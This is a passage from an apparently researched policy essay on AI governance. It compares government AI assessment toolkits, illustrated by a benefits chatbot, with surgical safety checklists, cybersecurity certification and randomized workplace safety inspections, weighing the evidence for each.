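Firewalls and tight control of user accounts protect a government AI system as they do any other software, because it runs on ordinary computers. If 40 people can edit the benefits chatbot's rule library, user account control is the relevant safeguard. But none of the five controls would detect that the chatbot gives reservists the wrong deadline.

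The evaluation also suggests that an organization can have a recognized management system and still lack basic protections. In a small sample of 53 organizations that held ISO 27001, a wider security standard, but not Cyber Essentials, 42% said they met only some of the Cyber Essentials technical controls. An AI team could similarly have a complete responsibility matrix and still lack basic protections.

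### Random inspections of workplaces

Governments also send inspectors, which differs from asking an organization to assess itself. California selected some workplaces in high-injury industries at random for safety inspections. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that inspectors had not visited. Relative to the comparison group, injuries fell by 9.5% after an inspection and the cost of injury claims by 26%. The researchers found no effect on jobs, sales or firm survival.

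In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) likened the study's method to a clinical trial, but a US Department of Labor review with the same title as the study rates the evidence as only "moderate". The researchers didn't have the list from which the inspectors had drawn the random sample, so they had to match the inspected firms with similar ones themselves. The two groups had similar injury rates and trends before the inspections, which makes the result fairly credible, but unmeasured differences could still have affected it.

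The same researchers later studied a federal programme that used an actual lottery to choose workplaces for inspection, which let them compare those chosen with those not chosen. The study covered 13,251 workplaces, mostly with injury rates well above the national average. According to *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, being chosen for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3% over four years. Among the workplaces that inspectors visited, the reduction was 4%. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time, so the evidence is suggestive but not conclusive.

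The true effect may be somewhat larger, because 24% of the workplaces not chosen in a given year were also inspected within the next three years. An inspection cost the agency about $3,400 and, on the central estimate, prevented 0.8 serious injuries. At about $4,250 per injury prevented, that would be good value.

The federal effect is less than half the size of the Californian one. The two studies covered different workplaces and counted different injuries, so the difference doesn't show that the Californian estimate was wrong. But the smaller federal figure is a reason for caution about expecting AI inspections to cut incidents by a tenth.

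Both studies compared inspections with no inspection rather than with self-assessment, so they can't establish that inspectors do better than a self-completed form. Inspectors do have some clear advantages. They can see that a saw is missing its guard regardless of what the employer wrote on a form, and they have no launch date to meet. The employer can also face a penalty.

AI inspectors would also need different methods, because a chatbot's faults appear only when someone asks the right question. An inspector could bring 300 questions that the benefits office had never seen and mark the answers on the spot. Selecting systems at random would be easy to copy if departments have complete inventories of them. It would also create a fair comparison group, which auditors lose when they pick the systems that worry them most.

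### How AI toolkits compare with the measures that worked

These studies suggest several conditions for success, though none of the studies tested the conditions separately.

| Condition | In the other fields | In AI toolkits |
|---|---|---|
| A short list of specific actions | 19 surgical items; five areas of cybersecurity | 106 questions in Canada; 12 sections in Australia's full assessment |
| Someone sees whether the action happened | Colleagues hear each surgical check; inspectors visit the workplace | The project team usually describes its own work |
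| Inaction has consequences | A firm can lose a government contract or face a penalty | Voluntary toolkits have none; mandatory ones depend on who checks |
| Harm is frequent and easy to count | Surgical complications, insurance claims, workplace injuries | Serious incidents are rare, and many go unnoticed |

A checklist's length may matter less than whether each item leads to an action. The 2009 team said in Harvard School of Public Health's *Hospital sites demonstrate surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications* that checklists must be "short, extremely simple, and carefully tested in the real world". But Urbach and colleagues cite a much longer checklist system, covering care from before surgery until discharge, that had a substantial effect. A long AI toolkit could therefore still work.

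Many of their questions, though, are about what a team should consider, such as how the design will reduce the burden on users, rather than whether somebody has done something, as on a surgical checklist. A surgical-style question for the benefits chatbot would be "Has an officer checked this month's allowance rates against the live rule library?"

Lack of observation is a clearer weakness of AI toolkits. In surgery, the nurse, surgeon and anaesthetist are in the same room when they confirm a step, so giving a false answer is at least awkward. An AI team may complete its assessment weeks after the work, and the official who approves it may never have seen the system. Canada partly addresses this by having outside reviewers compare the answers with the evidence, but only for systems rated Level II or above.

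Enforcement can backfire when it punishes people for incomplete forms. At the Canadian hospital, managers pursued nurses over blank boxes, so the nurses ticked them early. A government that disciplined AI teams for incomplete assessments might get the same response. Tying the consequences to something harder to fake, such as the result of a test by another office, would be safer. In Newsday's *Safety checklists for surgery may not lower deaths, complications*, the patient-safety expert Lucian Leape says some combination of incentives and sanctions might be needed, but leaders have to drive the change in culture.

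A safety measure is much easier to test and improve when the harm it is meant to prevent is frequent. Researchers need about 900 operations in each group to detect a fall in surgical complications from 11% to 7%, while the same formula calls for thousands of system-years to study serious AI incidents. Two hospitals of the kind in the 2009 study could supply that many operations in a few months. For the benefits office, the closest match to surgical complications is the chatbot's weekly count of seriously wrong answers, which is high enough to show fairly quickly whether a new check is helping.

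### The case for and against the analogy

The best argument for the analogy with surgery is that many AI failures are ordinary omissions by capable people, such as forgetting to update a rule or not testing what happens when a traveller saves a form and returns to it later. Surgeons know that patients need antibiotics, but the eight hospitals gave them properly in only 56% of the cases that called for them before they adopted the checklist. A well-timed reminder could help an AI team in the same way.

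Checklists may also help by getting people to talk, a benefit that does not depend on the technologies being similar. A help-desk worker may know that reservists keep getting bad answers when the developer does not. A short meeting before each release, in which everyone has to raise any concerns, would resemble the surgical team's pause before the first cut.

The main objection to comparing AI toolkits with the surgical checklist is that the surgical checklist reminds people to do things that already have good evidence behind them. Haynes and colleagues cite research in which antibiotics alone cut wound infections by 33% to 88%. Few items in AI toolkits have comparable support, and most user tests have examined only whether people find the tools easy to use. A checklist that gets a team to run a fairness test can't ensure that the test is a good one. Amsterdam's developers tested their welfare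 model for bias and corrected it, but the bias came back in a different form during the pilot.

Surgical teams also get much more practice with their checklists than AI teams get with their assessments, and far more feedback. A surgical team may go through its checklist several times a day, and most of the complications it hopes to prevent appear within weeks. An AI team may fill in an assessment twice in the life of a system, and a family that loses a grant because the system gave a wrong answer may never find out why.

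This objection is much stronger for design than for daily operation. Whether to build a benefits chatbot is a one-off judgement that 19 quick checks won't settle. But updating the rule library, changing the model and reviewing a sample of answers are routine jobs with known steps. If ten benefits offices ran similar chatbots, they could introduce a short checklist for those jobs office by office in random order, as the Norwegian specialties did, and compare their rates of wrong answers within a year.
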